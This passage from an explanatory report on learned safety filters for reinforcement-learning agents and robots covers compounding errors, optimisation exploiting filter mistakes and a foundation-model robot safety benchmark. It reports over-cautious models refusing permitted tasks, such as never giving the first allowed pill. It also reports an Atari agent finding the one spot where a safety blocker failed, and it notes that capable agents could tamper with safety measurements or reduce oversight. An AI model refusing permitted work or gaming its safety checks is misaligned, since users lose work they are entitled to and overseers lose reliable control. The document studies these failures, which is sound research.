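Sometimes the designer doesn't know what the agent should remember. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a network on whole stretches of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. The network reads each stretch step by step, updates a summary h of what has happened so far, and gives each step t a probability pₜ of being safe. The probability that the whole stretch is safe is the product

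p₀ × p₁ × … × p_T.

A single low value makes the product low, so the network can learn which steps made a stretch unsafe even though the labels don't mark them. The agent's policy also receives the summary, because it couldn't fully comply with the constraint without it. A fixed rule supplied the labels in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method works when human labelers make mistakes.

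### When conditions change

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then does damage with them in an office. It warns that learned safety checks may fail silently on data that differ from the training data. The network still produces a score, but the score may not indicate that the situation is unfamiliar.

Cao and colleagues saw a small version of this when they kept the old margins after switching to a second robot policy, which carried a bowl instead of groceries. The conventional score had cut the hazard rate from 26.9% to 1.6% with the first policy, but with the second it cut the rate only from 9.4% to 6.2%.

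*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) says these methods' inability to adapt is a significant barrier to using them where safety is critical, and proposes refining the safety value function during operation. This can help if a car's brakes wear down or a robot picks up a heavier load, but not if the office contains a hazard that the score l leaves out.

Earlier sections covered two further sources of error, cliffs that violate a smoothness assumption and discounting that makes doomed states look safe.

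### Why optimisation makes small errors worse

Suppose a robot can choose from 1,000 routes, 300 of which are dangerous shortcuts that earn more reward than any safe route. The safety score has a 99% chance of rejecting each shortcut and accepts every safe route, so on average 3 shortcuts pass. A robot that picked at random from the accepted routes would take a dangerous one about 0.4% of the time. A robot that picks the accepted route with the highest reward takes a dangerous one whenever at least one shortcut passes. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

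The score is equally accurate in both cases. The second robot does far worse because the highest-reward states among those scored as safe include the dangerous ones whose scores are too high. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent behaved like the second robot when it found the one corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to prevent its death.

Selection also makes a network learn cost estimates that are too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in agents with a cost budget. When such an agent is over budget, the learning algorithm favours the actions with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The lower estimate is 12 if both are too high,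 which happens a quarter of the time, and 8 otherwise. Its average is therefore 9, although neither estimate is biased on its own. Later updates use the low figure to estimate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads to those states.

The team compared the cost estimates of two standard algorithms with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found that both consistently underestimated the cost during training. Safety value functions should instead overestimate safety, because their equation takes the maximum over several estimated safety values. The equation also caps each value at the current score l(s), which limits the error, but a state from which failure is unavoidable can still be rated safe.

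Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states that the agent has recently visited and add a cost to states that resemble them. This reduced violations while keeping rewards comparable to those of other methods, but the agent has to enter some unsafe states before it can store them. The method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately overestimates risk. In five simulated robot tasks, it cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods.

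### A thousand chances to be wrong

A filter makes a decision at every step, so small error rates add up. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance at each step that the filter wrongly lets the agent into a dangerous state. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. To keep the total risk over those steps below 1%, the risk per step has to be about 0.001%.

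The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that they all come from one kind of object that the camera misreads, and that this object is present throughout one run in 1,000. The average error rate per step is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of runs contain any errors, and those runs have one at every step.

A learning agent can also make the errors more frequent. If it earns a high reward in a state that the filter wrongly accepts, it will learn to return there, so an error rate measured early in training may greatly underestimate the later rate.

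A backup check adds little protection if it misses the same dangerous actions as the first check. If two checks each miss 1% of dangerous actions, together they miss only 0.01% when their errors are independent, but they can miss up to 1% when their errors overlap.

### Too cautious to be useful

Designers could avoid many of these errors by making the score stricter everywhere, but the agent may then fail at its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) warn that constraints often make agents overly conservative and slow to learn. Heavy penalties early in training can also keep an agent from ever finding a better way to do the task.

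*From Words to Safety* (2025), a study of robot navigation, distinguishes two ways caution can stop a robot from reaching its goal. The vision system may mark too large an area as forbidden, or the filter may keep overriding the robot even though a safe route exists.

How much a rejection costs depends on what the filter does next. Cao and colleagues kept the matching score and its 20 mm margin fixed and compared several responses:

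| Response to a rejected action | Task success | Hazardous runs |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Stop moving | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Make a small correction, as a barrier filter does | 46.9% | 14.1% |

Stopping eliminated about two thirds of the successes and was no safer than moving away. The small correction preserved the robot's performance but kept the load near the edge of the forbidden region, where it often ended up too close to both terminals. This barrier filter was approximate and had no guarantee, so the result is weak evidence about certified ones.

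Stopping can be unsafe, so *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) requires a fallback that still satisfies every active protection when the robot cannot safely continue its task.

### Can engineers list every forbidden state?

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go as agents become more capable. *Exploring safe exploration*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger on the forum LessWrong, led to a discussion of what counts as an accident. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning researchers define safe exploration as avoiding mistakes that are accidental from the perspective of an engineer outside the system. Shah finds this definition sensible for a task such as training a self-driving car without any collisions, because engineers can use their own knowledge to guide the training. Shah doesn't think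 it makes sense for powerful AI systems.

Hubinger generally treats constraints as part of the agent's objective, written in a slightly different form. If that is right, a wrong safety score is the same kind of problem as a wrong reward, and more careful exploration won't solve it. Low and Kumar see no reason why safety costs should be easier to specify than rewards. Simple bans may still be easier to specify because, as Ray and colleagues argued, they carry over from one task to another, whereas each new task needs a new reward.

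Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, questions whether a sharp line separates accidents from other outcomes. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but engineers also want to avoid movements that wear the arm out faster. A graded score can represent both, but someone still has to decide where to put zero, the threshold for banning an outcome.

Sinha and colleagues credit existing methods with strong guarantees for physical safety, where engineers can describe the forbidden states. But they consider it infeasible to list every constraint for hazards that require common sense, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a space heater. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* adds that even a known requirement can be hard to turn into a score, since whether a person is safe may depend jointly on distance,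 force, temperature and what the robot is carrying.

These positions are compatible for bounded tasks. Most serious harm in driving involves a collision or leaving the road, so a few well-chosen scores cover most of it. The disagreement is about agents that can do many different things, and for these agents the case against a complete list seems stronger. A more capable agent can cause more kinds of harm and is better at finding states whose safety score is too high. It might also interfere with the measurements used to compute the score. The risks that Sinha and colleagues list include robots changing their environment to reduce oversight.

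### Six foundation models with robot arms

Someone who can't list every forbidden state might use a general-purpose AI model to recognise danger instead. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues published RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks for robots controlled by *foundation models*, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the hazards arise without the robot colliding with anything. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) uses a similar example, a cup of water carried above a laptop, to show that a collision-free path can still be unsafe.

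The team then added LEASH, a set of safety checks. A small, fast model assigns a score from 0 to 1 to each request, proposed action, pour, and gripper opening. The robot may proceed only if the score is above a threshold of 0.5 for requests and actions, or 0.3 for pours and gripper openings. Subtracting the threshold gives a safety score like those in earlier sections, except that the robot may not proceed when the result is exactly zero. The checking model and the model controlling the robot both receive the same 13 written safety rules.

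The table shows how often each model caused harm. Zhu and colleagues also count situations that would probably have led to damage without intervention, such as carrying a knife over a hand.

| Model | Simulation, no checks | Simulation, with LEASH | Real robot, no checks | Real robot, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
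| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Harm fell for every model. On the real robot, harmful runs fell from 22 of 65 to 5 of 65, but 13 runs per model are too few to say much about any one model. A model with no harmful runs in 13 could still have a true harm rate of about 20%.

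The models had the most trouble with tasks that required a safer route or method. In simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 52% of these runs without LEASH and in 6% with it. The models rarely failed because they forgot earlier information. Apart from the two weakest, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, they had only two such failures. Claude put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy, and Gemini put several pills into a cup when the user could take only one.

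The comparison doesn't show how much the checks contributed, because the models without LEASH didn't receive the written rules either. The rules may account for much of the difference. In simulation, the first check stopped only about half of the unsafe requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest.

The rules are also a list that closely matches the benchmark, including medication limits, allergies, flames near paper and drinks carried over electronics. LEASH therefore shows that a capable model can apply general written rules to scenes for which nobody wrote a formula. How the model would handle a hazard missing from the rules remains an open question.

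Several models were also too cautious. On the real robot, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude and Gemini never completed either of the two tasks that involved a knife near a person's hand, even though a mannequin stood in for the person. When the team replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra had completed 30 of 36 such runs safely. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also refused to give even the first, permitted pill in all 15 simulated medication runs.

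### Testing a score before use

The most direct test uses *held-out failures*, recorded failures not used to build the score. If the score marks all n of them as forbidden, the true miss rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Suppose an agent meets a dangerous state on 1% of its steps. To keep the chance of a miss at 0.001% per step, the score may miss at most one dangerous state in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,000 independent failures without a miss, which few robot experiments could collect.

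Testers should report error rates separately for safe and unsafe states, because overall accuracy can hide missed failures when most states are safe. In Kim and colleagues' wax pan test, a classifier using colour images was right 87% of the time. When they gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, its accuracy dropped to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained a classifier to recognise when an agent might hit a moving obstacle within two steps. It was 92% accurate, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.83 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. If missed dangers and false alarms were equally common, the classifier missed 17% of the dangerous states with the first algorithm and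 23% with the second.

The sample used to measure a check's accuracy also has to include rejected actions. The LEASH checks on individual actions were at least 98% accurate, but Zhu and colleagues could calculate this only for actions that the checks approved and the robot carried out. The stronger models proposed few harmful actions, so even a check that approved everything would have scored well on their actions. With GPT-6 Luna in control, 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed the action check.

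Designers can also use held-out failures to set the threshold. Kim and colleagues used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They recorded 50 spills and chose thresholds that should miss about 12% of future ones. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, a camera-only filter and a filter with a camera and a touch sensor each let the robot spill 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the touch sensor made the filter much less restrictive, raising the share of trials in which it allowed the motion from 18% to 60%.

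Cao and colleagues stress-tested the filters by deliberately making conditions worse. When they moved the battery to new positions, the filters that moved the load away reduced the hazard rate from 11.5% to between 0.5% and 3.1%. They also gave the filter wrong measurements. With the conventional score, independent errors in the positions of the two terminals, typically 20 mm, raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%. An error in the load's size, typically only 10 mm, raised it to 12%.

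The smaller error did more harm because it affected both distances in the same way. The conventional filter intervenes if either distance looks too short. Both distances look too long in a quarter of runs when the errors are independent, but in half of runs when the error is shared. Stress tests should therefore include faults that affect several measurements at once.

A margin can compensate for the remaining errors if it is at least as large as the largest one. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) similarly tightens its constraints to allow for learning errors.

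An error bound measured on randomly chosen states may not hold for the states that a reward-seeking agent prefers, because the score is most likely to overestimate the safety of those states. Testers should therefore train the agent against the score in simulation, check the states it chooses, and repeat the test whenever the agent or its task changes.
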